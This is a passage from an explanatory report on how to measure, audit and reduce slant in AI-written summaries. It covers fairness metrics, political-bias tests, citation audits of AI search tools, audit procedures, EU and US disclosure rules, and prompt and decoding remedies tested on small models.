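In two 2025 studies, people judged which of two summaries of the same eight product reviews was fairer, but the studies defined fairness differently. Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi (2025), who trained models to write fairer summaries in *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization*, measured coverage. Judges worked out what share of the distinct favourable opinions and of the distinct unfavourable ones each summary mentioned, then picked the summary with the more equal shares. In *Less Is More?*, Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) studied models made smaller by removing some of their parameters. Their judges picked the summary whose ratio of positive to negative opinions more closely matched that of the reviews.

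If judges count distinct opinions throughout, a perfect summary passes both tests, because covering the same share of each side leaves the ratio unchanged. But the tests can rank imperfect summaries differently. Suppose that the reviews of a kettle contain ten favourable opinions and five unfavourable ones:

| | Favourable opinions covered | Unfavourable opinions covered | Gap in coverage | Ratio |
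|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A | 1 of 10 | 1 of 5 | 10 points | 1 to 1 |
| Summary B | 8 of 10 | 5 of 5 | 20 points | 1.6 to 1 |

The coverage test favours A, and the ratio test favours B, which is closer to the original two to one. The ratio test gives the better answer here, because a summary that says almost nothing covers little of either side and so has a small coverage gap, and an empty summary would have none.

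The tests differ more when opinions repeat. Li and colleagues give an example in which 67% of reviews are positive and mostly discuss two topics, while the 33% that are negative are spread evenly over four. Matching the proportions of the reviews would favour a summary that makes one of the positive points twice, while covering distinct points equally would favour one that makes each point once. Huang, Fayek and Zhang told their judges to identify distinct opinions and then compare each summary with "the original reviews' ratio", so a judge could have counted either reviews or distinct opinions.

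Neither weighting points by how many reviewers make them nor treating them equally is always right. If 60 buyers praise a kettle's speed and one praises its colour, a digest that presents these as two equal points hides what most buyers cared about. But a single report that the handle came off may matter more than the sixtieth compliment about speed. A digest can avoid some of this conflict by indicating how many buyers made each point, as in "most buyers praised the speed, and one reported a broken handle".

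Li and colleagues also asked people to judge 25 summaries on which the two definitions conflict. The judgements fitted equal coverage in 17 cases and proportional representation in eight. This supports equal coverage less strongly than it seems to, because the judges first had to list all the distinct opinions, which steers them towards counting each opinion once. Judges who follow a definition can show that people are able to apply it, but not that it is right. Even with instructions, judges in all three papers agreed only moderately.

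### OpenAI's test for political bias

Companies have to choose standards too. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) sets out five categories of political bias in ChatGPT's answers:

- User invalidation: dismissing the user's viewpoint, for example by putting their words in scare quotes.
- User escalation: repeating and amplifying the user's political stance.
- Personal political expression: presenting political opinions as the model's own.
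- Asymmetric coverage: emphasising one perspective or omitting others where several legitimate viewpoints exist and the user didn't ask for one side.
- Political refusals: declining to discuss a political question without a valid reason.

Asymmetric coverage is the category that matters most for summaries. Its definition sensibly allows for users who ask for only one side, and it tries to prevent false balance by counting only legitimate viewpoints. But whoever applies the definition must still decide which viewpoints are legitimate, which is the hardest decision. The definition also doesn't specify how much space each viewpoint should get.

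The test has about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, with wording that ranges from charged liberal to charged conservative, and a model scores every answer from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased). OpenAI reported that GPT-5's scores were about 30% lower than those of its earlier models. Among those earlier models, o3 had a worst-case score of 0.138 and GPT-4o had one of 0.107. Bias appeared mostly in answers to emotionally charged questions, and strongly worded liberal questions led to more bias than strongly worded conservative ones. When bias appeared, asymmetric coverage was among the three most common forms.

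OpenAI wrote the questions, the definitions and the reference answers, and used its GPT-5 thinking model to grade responses, including that model's own. A grader with the same biases as the model it grades will tend to miss them. OpenAI checked the grader against the reference answers, but those answers reflect OpenAI's own idea of objectivity, so the check can't reveal a slant in that idea. The detailed test covered US English and left out web search, so it didn't measure bias in the choice of sources.

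OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That total includes help with code, recipes and homework. If one response in 1,000 were about politics, 0.01% of all responses would equal a tenth of the political ones. The estimate also depends on the cut-off for counting a response as biased, since even the reference answers didn't score zero. The test is better suited to comparing OpenAI's models with one another than to showing that any of them is fair.

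### Counting points automatically

Counting by hand is slow, so researchers use software that splits the source set and the summary into points, matches the two lists, labels which side each point supports, and counts the points on each side. An error at any of these steps can distort the result.

How a tool splits text into points determines how many there are to count. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) compares what two tools do with the same two sentences. One sentence places France in Europe, and the other gives its population as of 2026, excluding overseas departments. VeriScore extracts two points from them, while RefChecker extracts four because it counts the year and the exclusion separately. Splitting the reports of the ten trials differently could change the result even if the summary stayed the same. If the report of the harmful trial listed four side effects and the tool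 counted each as a point, harm would grow from 10% to 31% of the source set. The distance of the summary that cites three benefits and one null result would rise from 0.45 to 0.52.

The points a model extracts from a text are usually accurate. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers checked 410 points that a model had extracted from 15 answers. Only one misstated the original, and another 13 (3.2%) made no sense without their context. But a list of accurate points can still split one side's material too finely. Models are also imperfect at checking how a text was split. In *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), a model's ratings of extraction quality correlated with people's ratings at 0.6, and its counts of missing points correlated with theirs at 0.68.

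Matching is harder because a summary rarely repeats its sources word for word. Many tools use an entailment model, which estimates the probability that one text implies another. Li and colleagues split each summary into simple statements and each document into chunks of 100 words. A document's coverage is the highest probability that any of its chunks implies a given statement, averaged over all the statements. Equal Coverage, their measure for one summary, is the average absolute difference between each side's coverage and the coverage of all documents together, so a perfectly fair summary scores zero.

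Unlike the coverage rate defined above, this measures how much of the summary each document supports, not how much of each document the summary includes. If a review makes ten points and the summary consists of just one of them, the review still gets full coverage. Statements about quantity are also a problem, since a single review can't imply that "most buyers were happy". Li and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't test the entailment model's accuracy on reviews and tweets, because no suitable test data existed.

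Entailment models did poorly at detecting omissions in *COVERAGE-TRACE*. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) made 80 pairs of summaries in which one included a particular fact and the other left it out. They scored each method by how often it would rank a summary with an omission as more suspect than one without. The best entailment method scored 0.64, where 0.5 is chance.

Their own method changes the source instead of searching the summary. If the source says that nearly three quarters of primary schools performed well, they change this to two thirds and measure how much the change lowers the probability a language model assigns to the summary. The probability should fall sharply if the summary includes the figure and barely change if it doesn't. With several such changes per fact, the method scored between 0.76 and 0.83, depending on the model. But merely rewording the fact also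 affected the result. Correcting for this reduced the scores with one change per fact from 0.71–0.78 to 0.59–0.62. So the method partly detects shared wording rather than shared meaning.

Deciding which side a point supports is simplest when the sources come with labels, but a label for a whole document may not fit everything in it. Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi classed a review as positive if it gave four or five stars. One positive review of a handbag said the buyer had expected a bigger bag but liked the size, which could count as a mild complaint, praise or both. Similarly, a medical trial might find a benefit for women and none for men.

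Repetition can then distort the final count. In the handbag example, the software listed "looks cheap and stiff" and "bag arrived cheap looking and not as expected" as separate complaints. In the study by Huang, Fayek and Zhang, a summary of a coffee filter had two sentences saying that the product wasn't recommended for people who want to use K-Cups, and both were labelled negative. The choice of categories also affects the measured distance. If an auditor merged "no effect" and "harm" into "no benefit", the distance of the favourable summary of the ten trials would fall from 0.60 to 0.45.

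### Language models as judges

A researcher can skip these steps and ask a language model how complete or balanced a summary is. *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* tested this on 370 summaries made from known sets of key points, which gave the true coverage rate of each. A small model's scores from 1 to 5 had a correlation of 0.71 with the true rates, the highest of any method tested. But when the task was to pick the more complete of two summaries, the model was right 74% of the time, compared with 82% for BERTScore, an older method that compares the meaning of words.

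Model judges are much worse at detecting a missing fact than an added or altered one. Fox and colleagues took accurate notes of the kind AI tools might write after a medical consultation, removed, added or altered one fact, and had a model score both versions against the transcript. Across eight ways of asking, the model scored the faulty version lower 79% to 94% of the time when a fact had been added or altered. When a fact had been removed, it did so only 50% to 63% of the time, where chance is 50%.

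In practice, a judge sees only one version of a note. Under that condition, the best scored design flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Telling the judge to look for missing information made it flag more notes of both kinds.

An omission leaves no text for the judge to examine. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that models struggled to identify what had been removed from a document and did worse when less was missing. Marking the gaps with placeholders helped a lot, but an auditor would already have to know where the omissions were to add the placeholders.

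Fox and colleagues got better results when they had the model list the facts in the transcript and then check whether each one was in the note. One version of this flagged 36.9% of notes with omissions and 6.2% of complete notes. That version also let the model reason at greater length than the eight original designs did, which may account for some of the gain. It still missed nearly two thirds of the faulty notes, and it usually missed an omission if the note mentioned the fact in passing elsewhere. But listing facts and checking each one covers most of the steps in calculating a coverage rate, and despite the faults of counting, it is a better use of a model than asking whether anything is missing.

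These judges all came from one model family. A model from another family did better on single notes with one of the designs. It flagged about 20% of the notes with omissions and at most 3.6% of the complete ones but, like the others, was much better at spotting additions. Medical notes also have no opposing sides, so the experiment doesn't show whether judges overlook one side's points more than the other's.

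### Why framing and order escape the count

A list of points doesn't record which result comes first or which gets a full description, so the unfavourable summary of the ten trials has a distance of 0. The same would happen with the health insurance summaries by Giannouris and colleagues. A tool that extracts the annual limit from "just $8,900" drops the slanted word "just" and records $8,900, which matches the source.

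Counting words instead of points catches some of this. The harmful trial takes up 17 of the unfavourable summary's 33 words, and the distance calculated from shares of words is about 0.42. But the plain version ("Six found no effect, three found a benefit and one found harm") is fair and still scores about 0.24, because "six" takes no more words than "one". Giving extra weight to whatever comes first would account for the opening sentence, but somebody would have to decide how much extra weight to give it.

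Wording needs a separate measure. The sentiment-change score that Alessa and colleagues used can detect a shift in tone, but it doesn't show whether the shift is justified. *Structuring the Space of Perspectives* suggests testing the choice of information, the arguments and the framing separately, since framing can reveal emphasis that the other two don't. In a single combined score, good coverage would make up for loaded wording, and the unfavourable summary would pass again.

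## How can a summary be audited?

If the council officer from the earlier example publishes an AI-written review concluding that car bans help shops, a sceptical trader could audit the review by comparing it with the studies. The trader could also audit the tool by asking it many questions and counting how often its answers lean the same way. Neither audit can replace the other. Even if the trader knew that one in ten of the tool's reviews favoured the side with less evidence, they wouldn't know whether this review was one of them.

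What an auditor can establish also depends on what they can see:

| Auditor | Can see | Can check | Can't check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | The text and perhaps its citations | Whether the cited pages support the text, and what it left out of them | What the prompt asked for and which documents the tool rejected |
| Publisher | Also the prompt, the source set and any discarded drafts | Whether a different prompt or source set changes the conclusion | What the system prompt contributed |
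| Provider | Also the system prompt, the model version and the search logs | Which step introduced the slant | Drafts that the publisher made with another company's product |

The provider can see the most about how a summary was produced, but it has a commercial interest in the audit's result. Independent researchers usually see only what a reader sees of each answer, though they can collect thousands of answers.

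Some claims are too vague to audit. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, requires a claim to specify four things: the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records an auditor needs and who can supply them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our agent is safe" does not meet these requirements. If a necessary record is missing, the auditor gives the verdict "undecidable" and names the record. By the same reasoning, "This review is fair" is too vague to audit, but an auditor could check the claim "This review reports benefit and harm in the same proportions as the 56 studies that the tool retrieved" if someone kept the list of those studies.

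### How DeepTRACE works

Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, built an automated audit that needs only what a user can see. They put 303 questions to nine public AI search and deep research tools. Of these, 168 were debate questions from ProCon, a website that presents both sides of contested issues, and 135 came from experts in fields such as meteorology and medicine. The audit then processes each answer in five steps, using GPT-5 by default wherever a step calls for judgement:

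1. The model splits the answer into statements and marks the ones that are relevant to the question. For debate questions, it also labels each statement as pro, con or neutral towards the view that the question implies.
2. For debate questions, the model rates how confident the answer sounds, from 1 to 5.
3. Software downloads the text of every source the tool listed. About 15% of the links returned an error, and the researchers excluded those sources from checks that needed the text.
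4. Software builds a citation matrix, a grid with a row for each statement and a column for each source. A cell has a tick if the statement cites the source.
5. The model fills in a second grid of the same shape, the factual-support matrix. Here a cell has a tick if the source supports the statement, whether or not the statement cites it.

Comparing the grids shows how accurate and thorough the citations are. In the paper's illustration, an answer has seven statements, six of them relevant, and five sources. Four of its seven citations point to a source that supports the statement, so its citation accuracy is 4/7. The factual-support matrix has ten ticks, each marking a source that supports a statement. The answer cited four of these ten, so its citation thoroughness is 4/10. One relevant statement has no ticks, so it counts as unsupported.

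The two scores for slant apply only to debate questions. An answer is one-sided unless it contains at least one pro statement and at least one con statement. It is overconfident if it is one-sided and also has the top confidence rating of 5. These are the results for the deep research tools as of August 2025:

| Tool | One-sided | Overconfident | Unsupported statements | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
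| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 15.2% | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| YouChat | 63.1% | 19.6% | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Perplexity | 63.1% | 5.6% | 97.5% | 58.0% |
| Gemini | 80.1% | 11.2% | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| Copilot | 94.8% | 0.0% | 90.2% | 62.1% |

Copilot's answers were nearly always one-sided but never overconfident, so a cautious tone is no sign of balance.

### What the one-sided score misses

An answer needs only one opposing statement to pass. The favourable summary of the ten supplement trials would pass if the model labelled its mention of the harmful trial as a con statement, even though the summary omits the six trials that found no effect. A report with 99 statements for a policy and one against it would also pass. The score can also be too harsh, because an answer with only neutral statements counts as one-sided.

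Longer answers have more chances to pass by mentioning the other side. GPT-5's reports averaged about 142 statements, of which 87.5% were relevant, while Copilot's answers averaged about 37, of which 13.2% were relevant. A typical GPT-5 report therefore had roughly 124 relevant statements and a typical Copilot answer had five, which could explain part of the gap between them. With so many relevant statements, 54.7% is surprisingly high for GPT-5, and mislabelled statements may be part of the reason.

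The researchers compared the AI judge with people on two tasks, but not on the pro and con labels that determine the one-sided score. The judge's confidence ratings had a correlation of 0.72 with human ratings of 100 answers, and its decisions about factual support had a correlation of 0.62 with human decisions in 100 cases. The audit included about 80,000 decisions about support, so random errors should largely cancel out in the averages, but a consistent bias would not. The judge, GPT-5, also evaluated its own answers, which scored best on most measures.

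Some of the results are hard to reconcile. Perplexity's reports contained about six citations each, and 58% of citations were accurate, which implies three or four supported statements per report. Yet only 2.5% of its relevant statements had support from any source. Both figures can be correct only if nearly all the accurate citations were attached to statements the model classified as irrelevant.

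The debate questions were also leading. One was "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" A user who asks this, like one who asks "Why did the later start go so well?", is requesting reasons for one side, so a one-sided answer is partly what they asked for. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues show that GPT-5 gave one-sided answers to both the pro and the con version of the same debate. The rates therefore reflect both default slant and the tendency to follow the user's view, and neutral questions would probably have produced lower rates.

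Each row in the grids is a statement from the answer, so a point that the answer left out has no row, and refining the labels would not reveal it. To find omissions, an auditor could build another grid with a row for each point in the sources, tick the points that the answer includes, and calculate a coverage rate for each side.

### Claims in Google's AI Overviews

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, audited one product on a larger scale. Between 13 March and 21 April 2026, they entered 55,393 trending searches into Google. For 7,583 of them, Google showed an AI Overview, a summary above the search results. A model split the overviews into individual claims and compared 98,020 of these with the full text of the pages each overview cited.

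The cited pages supported 89.0% of the claims. Another 7.0% appeared in none of the cited pages, a cited page contradicted 2.7%, and the cited pages disagreed with one another about 1.4%. The paper labels the 7.0% "omitted", but these are claims the summary added that are missing from the sources.

The true rate of unsupported claims is probably below 11%. The researchers didn't collect pages from social media and video sites, and many of the claims they counted as unsupported came from overviews that cited at least one such page. If those pages supported all of these claims, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts also inflated the measured rate, because the cited pages had often changed by the time the researchers saved them.

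The checking seems more reliable than in DeepTRACE. Two people reviewed 100 of the model's verdicts, 20 for each of its five labels, and 98 matched the agreed human label. The splitting step was weaker, missing about 17% of the facts in a sample of 100 overviews.

This audit measures whether sources support an overview's claims, not whether the overview is balanced. An overview that took only the favourable sentences from eight pages could score 100%. The rate of unsupported claims was lower for health (5.2%) and politics (6.4%) than overall, but this doesn't show that overviews on those subjects were fair. Half of the searches were about sport, where slant matters less.

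Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery found that, on average, 29.8% of the websites a Google overview cited were not on the first page of ordinary results, so readers can't see everything the system had to choose from by scrolling down. The cited sites had an average credibility score of 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.61 for the whole first page. But the first three links alone scored slightly higher than the cited sites. Whether the overviews use more credible sources than the search page therefore depends on how far down the page the auditor assumes people look.

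An audit of a system should also count the times it produces no summary. Google's overviews appeared for 64.7% of searches phrased as questions but only 7.5% of searches about politics. If the system withholds overviews on the subjects where slant is most likely, a sample of the overviews that do appear will make it look more balanced than it would be if it answered every search.

### Auditing what a search tool read

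An answer can cite its sources perfectly after a search that found mostly one side. To measure this, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, start from a pool of documents that they fix in advance. Each document *i* has a score *Y* between −1 and 1 for how strongly it opposes or supports a claim. With *N* documents in the pool, the evidence as a whole has the average

*θ* = (1/*N*) Σ *Yᵢ*

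The auditor compares *θ* with the average score of the documents the tool opened. The difference shows how far the search shifted the evidence before the model wrote anything.

In one experiment, a public deep research agent investigated 36 debate topics, with either the supporting or the opposing documents ranked first. Reordering the same pool of documents changed the average score of the first two the agent selected by 0.58, on a scale spanning two points. By the fourth round of searching, 63.9% of the paired runs were using different search terms because the agent had read different documents. Ranking had a smaller effect on questions from medical reviews.

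Xiao and colleagues also propose a way to estimate *θ* from a biased search. A model predicts the score of every document in the pool, and the method corrects these predictions using the documents the agent read and a log of how likely the agent was to select each one. For the public agent, this had an average error of 0.23, compared with 0.57 for averaging the documents read. But the predictions alone had an error of 0.24, so the log added little. It was more useful for the medical questions, where the errors were 0.158 with the full method, 0.174 from the documents read and 0.257 from predictions alone.

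The corrected estimate doesn't show how much the search distorted the evidence. If the method works, corrected estimates are the same whichever documents came first, so comparing two of them would suggest that the order made no difference. To measure the distortion, an auditor has to change the order and run the search again.

Only the provider is likely to have logs this detailed. But anyone who knows how many documents were out of reach can calculate how much they might matter. If a tool could not reach a share *ρ* of the pool, and the documents it could reach have an average of *r*, then *θ* must lie between

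(1 − *ρ*)*r* − *ρ*  and  (1 − *ρ*)*r* + *ρ*

In the car-ban example, the tool could reach 32 of the 40 studies that found a benefit and 24 of the 60 that found harm. If each study scores 1 for benefit or −1 for harm, the 56 it could reach average 0.14. It could not reach the other 44, so *ρ* is 0.44 and *θ* lies between −0.36 and 0.52. (The actual value is −0.20.) An auditor who didn't know what the missing studies found could still tell the council that the evidence might point either way.

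### A procedure for one summary

Someone with the council's prompt and sources can investigate its review more directly. They should first save the prompt, sources, published text, date and model version, because providers change and retire models. Before testing, they should also write down which standard of fairness they are using and what result would count as slant. An auditor who decides this after seeing results can keep trying tests until the review fails one, much as someone prompt-hacking keeps trying prompts until one gives the result they want.

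| Test | Detects | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the prompt many times | An unusual draft that someone may have picked | Slant that all the drafts share |
| Reverse the question | Conclusions that follow the user's view | Slant that is the same in both answers |
| Remove the viewpoint | Slant from the role, tone or emphasis in the user's prompt | Slant from the sources, the model or the system prompt |
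| Shuffle or swap the sources | Dependence on order, on one document or on one person's selection | Evidence missing from every version |
| List what was excluded and why | Uneven access and one-sided screening | Documents that no search found |
| Have experts check omissions blind | Missing points and loaded framing | Blind spots that the experts share |

The auditor reruns the prompt, each time in a new conversation with the assistant's memory off and with the same model, settings and sources. Thirty runs are enough to show that a draft is rare. If a prompt produced reviews as favourable as the published one 10% of the time, there would be only a 4% chance of seeing none in 30 runs. Whoever scores the drafts shouldn't know which one the council published. An unusual draft isn't proof of prompt-hacking, since someone who made only one draft could have got it by luck. The discarded drafts,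 or a log showing that there were none, would show which happened.

**Reversing the question.** If the officer asked "Why do car bans help shops?", the auditor also asks "Why do car bans harm shops?" and "How do car bans affect shops?" The question about harm should produce more material about harm, but a change in the overall findings attributed to the studies is a warning sign. The auditor runs each version several times because answers to the same question also vary, as Yun and colleagues found.

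An auditor can delete phrases that signal a viewpoint, such as "for the high street improvement team" or "keep it upbeat", one at a time to see which ones change the summary. If the slant remains after all of them are removed, the user's wording isn't the main cause. Running the same request through the developer's programming interface, without the product's system prompt, can help separate the effect of the product's instructions from the model's own tendencies. The comparison is imperfect if the product also uses different search tools or settings.

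An auditor can reorder the documents to see whether the model gives more weight to whichever comes first. Removing one document at a time shows whether the conclusion depends on a single study, which a fair review would mention. Swapping the publishers' names without changing the text shows whether a document's origin affects how the model treats it. The most revealing swap is to have someone else choose the sources from the same pool, as Lahlou and colleagues did for food systems. Shuffling files that a user has pasted in won't reproduce the ranking effect that Xiao and colleagues found, because that effect arises when an agent reads the first results before deciding what to search for next.

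**Listing exclusions.** A list of every document the search returned should record whether the tool cited it, read it without citing it, rejected it or failed to open it, and why. The auditor can then compare the conclusions of the included and excluded documents. In the car-ban example, this would show that the tool left out most of the unfavourable studies but few of the favourable ones. A second search using the opponents' vocabulary, such as "parking" and "lost trade", may find documents that the first search missed. The reasons for each exclusion should come from records made during the search, because a model asked afterwards why it ignored a study can write a plausible explanation that had nothing to do with the selection.

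**Checking omissions blind.** Before seeing any summary, experts read the sources and list the points a fair summary needs. They then assess the published text alongside several reruns in the same format, without knowing who commissioned it, what the prompt was or which version is which. Human time is best spent on this check because model judges are poor at noticing missing facts. The work is slow, though, as one of Lahlou's co-authors found when filling the gaps in Claude's review. At least two experts should take part, preferably with different views on the subject, because even researchers on the same team can disagree about which papers matter.

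The tests are most informative when used together. If reruns resemble the published review and a neutral prompt leads to the same conclusion, but an independently chosen set of sources reverses it, the original sources are the likely cause of that conclusion. The tests do not show whether anyone meant to mislead.

The trader has only the published text, but can still read the sources it cites, ask the same tool a neutral question and search for studies it leaves out. If the council won't release its prompt, the trader can show that the review is slanted but not that the council asked for the slant. In Zhao's terms, the accusation of prompt-hacking is undecidable without the prompt.

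### Fixing the prompt and sources in advance

Authors can make an audit much easier by publishing a plan before they generate the summary. The plan would list the prompt, the model and its settings, the search terms, the rules for including documents, the number of drafts and the method for choosing between them. Anyone could then compare the plan with what the authors did.

A plan doesn't prevent someone from trying 20 prompts in private and registering the one that worked. That is harder if authors register the prompt before collecting the sources, or if somebody else runs it. Authors can also commit to running the prompt on a model that doesn't exist yet, as Thomas and colleagues proposed for text annotation, because a prompt that produces a false result on one model often doesn't produce it on the next.

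*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that a log of a deep research tool's actions isn't enough. It proposes linking every key claim to specific evidence and showing contradictions instead of glossing over them. In the supplement example, a reader who clicked on the claimed benefit would find three trials that support it and six that found no effect. This would expose much of the slant in the favourable summary. But the links start from claims in the report, so a subject the report omits would have no links.

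Medical researchers already have rules for documenting their reviews. A systematic review follows a protocol that sets out in advance how its authors will find and assess studies. A joint position statement by Flemyng (2025) explains how four organisations that produce or support such reviews, including Cochrane and the Campbell Collaboration, expect authors to use AI. It builds on recommendations called RAISE (Responsible use of AI in Evidence Synthesis). Authors remain accountable for a review's content, methods and findings, whatever software they use. According to Cochrane, they must also report their use of AI transparently and ensure it does not compromise the review's rigour.

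How much this helps an auditor depends on what authors report. An auditor could check the AI steps if given the prompts, the model version and the excluded studies, but not if told only "We used AI to draft the summary". Authors should also state which version of the guidance they followed, because it changes quickly. Knowledgespeak's *Cochrane selects Laser AI and Nested Knowledge for evidence synthesis platform study* mentions further guidance from March 2026 on using AI at each stage of a review, and Nested Knowledge's *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis*, a guide by a software vendor, refers to a version of RAISE from April 2026. The position statement covers people who write reviews with the four organisations, so it doesn't bind a council or an online shop.

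### What EU law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers of AI systems to put a machine-readable mark in the output and make it detectable as AI-generated. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply these duties to AI-generated summaries but exempt translations and grammar corrections. According to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026), systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply with the marking duty, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The law firm also notes that robust ways of marking text remain limited.

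The other duty falls on organisations that use AI to write text and publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. They must tell readers that AI generated or altered it, with some exceptions. The Commission's examples show where the line falls:

| Text | Must readers be told? |
|---|---|
| AI summary, on a newspaper's website, of an article about a town council's decision | Yes, if nobody reviewed it |
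| AI summary of an article, after an editor's review and with the publisher taking responsibility | No |
| News summary that a chatbot gives only to the user who asked for it | No |
| AI-altered product description with no claims about matters such as health or safety | No |

The council's review of car bans would therefore need a label unless a suitable person had reviewed it and someone held editorial responsibility. The reviewer must examine the substance and at least check the facts, so a spelling check isn't enough. A summary that is accurate but slanted could pass a fact check, and the council then wouldn't have to disclose that AI wrote it.

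Article 50 covers only whether AI wrote the text. It does not require anyone to disclose the prompt, the system prompt or the set of sources. The European Commission also states in its guidelines that providers need not keep a full record of where content came from and how it changed. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the law means.

### What US agencies can ask for

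US federal procurement rules cover more of the system, but only for language models that agencies buy. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum by the budget director, implements an executive order against "woke AI". One of its principles forbids developers from intentionally building in partisan judgements unless the user asked for them or can readily see them.

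The memorandum sets two levels of disclosure. Agencies must request four things from every vendor:

- a policy on acceptable use
- summary documents about the model, system or data
- resources for users
- a way to report outputs that violate the principles

None of these has to include the system prompt. An agency that decides it needs more may ask for system prompts, particularly any instructions for when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. It may also request bias test results, such as those from paired prompts on political topics, and features that make a model cite its sources. If a reseller has added its own system prompt or filters, the agency can ask about those too.

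This optional level comes closest to what an auditor of slant would want, but the vendor supplies the test results itself and gives the information to the agency, not the public. Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, criticises the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts, which agencies must amend only where practicable. The memorandum also excludes national security systems and expires in December 2027 unless the budget director extends it.

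The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, has proposed a separate contract clause on language models. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) describes a revised draft from June, which would set requirements for protecting government data, intellectual property and ethical AI development. The clause was still a proposal on 3 August, when the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an industry group, submitted its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026).

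The memorandum's disclosures describe a product as a whole and don't include the prompt an official typed or the documents used for a particular summary. An agency that might later need to audit a summary therefore has to keep those records itself.

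## Which remedies reduce slant?

An audit can find slant, but only someone who controls part of the process can remove it. The prompt's writer can reword it or split the task into steps. The model's developer can retrain the model or change how it chooses words, and the page's designer can put other information beside the summary. Most tests of these remedies used small or old models, and few measured whether readers ended up better informed.

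### Eighteen methods and their costs

Alessa and colleagues tested 18 methods on three small open models: Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-mini. Three of the methods were for fact-checking news and 15 were for summaries. The simplest, which anyone can add to a prompt, was an instruction to be unbiased, keep the original sentiment and not leave out any part of the text. Another method split the text into thirds, had the model summarise each third within a fixed share of the total length, and joined the results.

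A third method changed the probabilities from which the model picks its next word, so it needs access to the model. It multiplied the probability of negative words by 0.3, doubled the probability of keywords from the middle of the text, and rescaled all the probabilities to sum to 1. If the negative word "flimsy" had a 20% chance of coming next and the method reweighted no other word, its chance would fall to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.80), or about 7%.

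The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B on product reviews. Coverage is the average similarity in meaning between the summary and each third of the review.

| Method | Changed sentiment | Favoured the start | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5% | 7.0% | 0.843 |
| Instruction to be unbiased | 15.2% | 22.9% | 0.889 |
| Separate summary of each third | 15.1% | 15.1% | 0.910 |
| Fewer negative words | 13.6% | 18.4% | 0.858 |

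Making negative words less likely preserved sentiment best, but the gain was nine reviews in 1,000 and could be chance. Separate summaries gave the best coverage. In 89 of 90 comparisons across the three models and both kinds of text, the methods made summaries favour the start more often, but the shift can be small. With separate summaries, the similarity of Llama 3 8B's summaries to the first third of the text rose from 0.855 to 0.925, but their similarity to the middle rose almost as much, from 0.837 to 0.904.

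The remedies' effect on sentiment depended heavily on the model. For reviews, all 15 methods reduced sentiment changes in Phi-3-mini, which started with the worst rate, but all 15 increased them in Llama 3.2 3B. The instruction to be unbiased cut Phi-3-mini's rate from 34.5% to 25.5% and raised Llama 3.2 3B's from 14.9% to 24.0%. A company therefore has to test a remedy on the model it uses.

The wording of these prompts may matter less than it seems. On Llama 3 8B, summaries of reviews favoured the start between 21.8% and 22.9% of the time under all five prompting methods, even though the methods were quite different. Something the methods shared, perhaps the format of the request, probably caused most of the change. Prompts that ask for accuracy or fairness have also had disappointing results elsewhere. Peters and Chin-Yee found this with scientific abstracts, and Huang and colleagues found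 it, less uniformly, with news.

Lowering the odds of negative words can only correct a summary that is too negative. It helps when a model turns praise into neutral prose, but it also makes "burned" less likely to appear when a customer writes that a kettle's handle came off and burned them. A shop could call the setting a bias correction and use it to get more favourable summaries of every product. *Logit Reweighting for Topic-Focused Summarization* (2025) openly uses the same technique to steer summaries, changing word probabilities to favour a chosen topic.

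### Counting opinions before summarising

A prompt can ask for numbers instead of balance. In *REFER*, Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) told models to work out how many reviews were positive and how many were negative, then write a summary that reflected those frequencies. They took the idea from the psychological finding that people reason better about frequencies such as "eight out of ten" than about abstract probabilities. In the supplement example, a model that had just written "six found no effect, three found a benefit and one found harm" should be less likely to leave out the six that found no effect.

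They tested five models on 900 sets of eight Amazon reviews and 900 sets of 30 political tweets. Counting alone helped some models and hurt others. It usually worked better with an instruction to be fair or to think step by step. For GPT-4o-mini on reviews, adding counting to step-by-step reasoning lowered one unfairness score from 30.2 to 25.9 and the share of summaries classed as unfair from 55.2% to 51.4%. A caption in the paper labels such reductions as regressions, but the text makes sense only if they are improvements.

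The share of tweet summaries classed as unfair stayed close to 66.7% regardless of the model or prompt. Two thirds of the tweet sets were deliberately lopsided, so this measure may have classed almost every summary of a lopsided set as unfair and missed any gradual improvement.

Small models don't always follow the instruction to count before assessing. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B went straight to assessing the product, while the 70B version counted first. Summaries were fairest when the researchers included the true counts in the prompt. An online shop could easily do this, because its customers leave star ratings. A council officer with a folder of studies would have to classify them first, and a count would still mislead if one study were a hundred times larger than the others.

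### Looking for the other side

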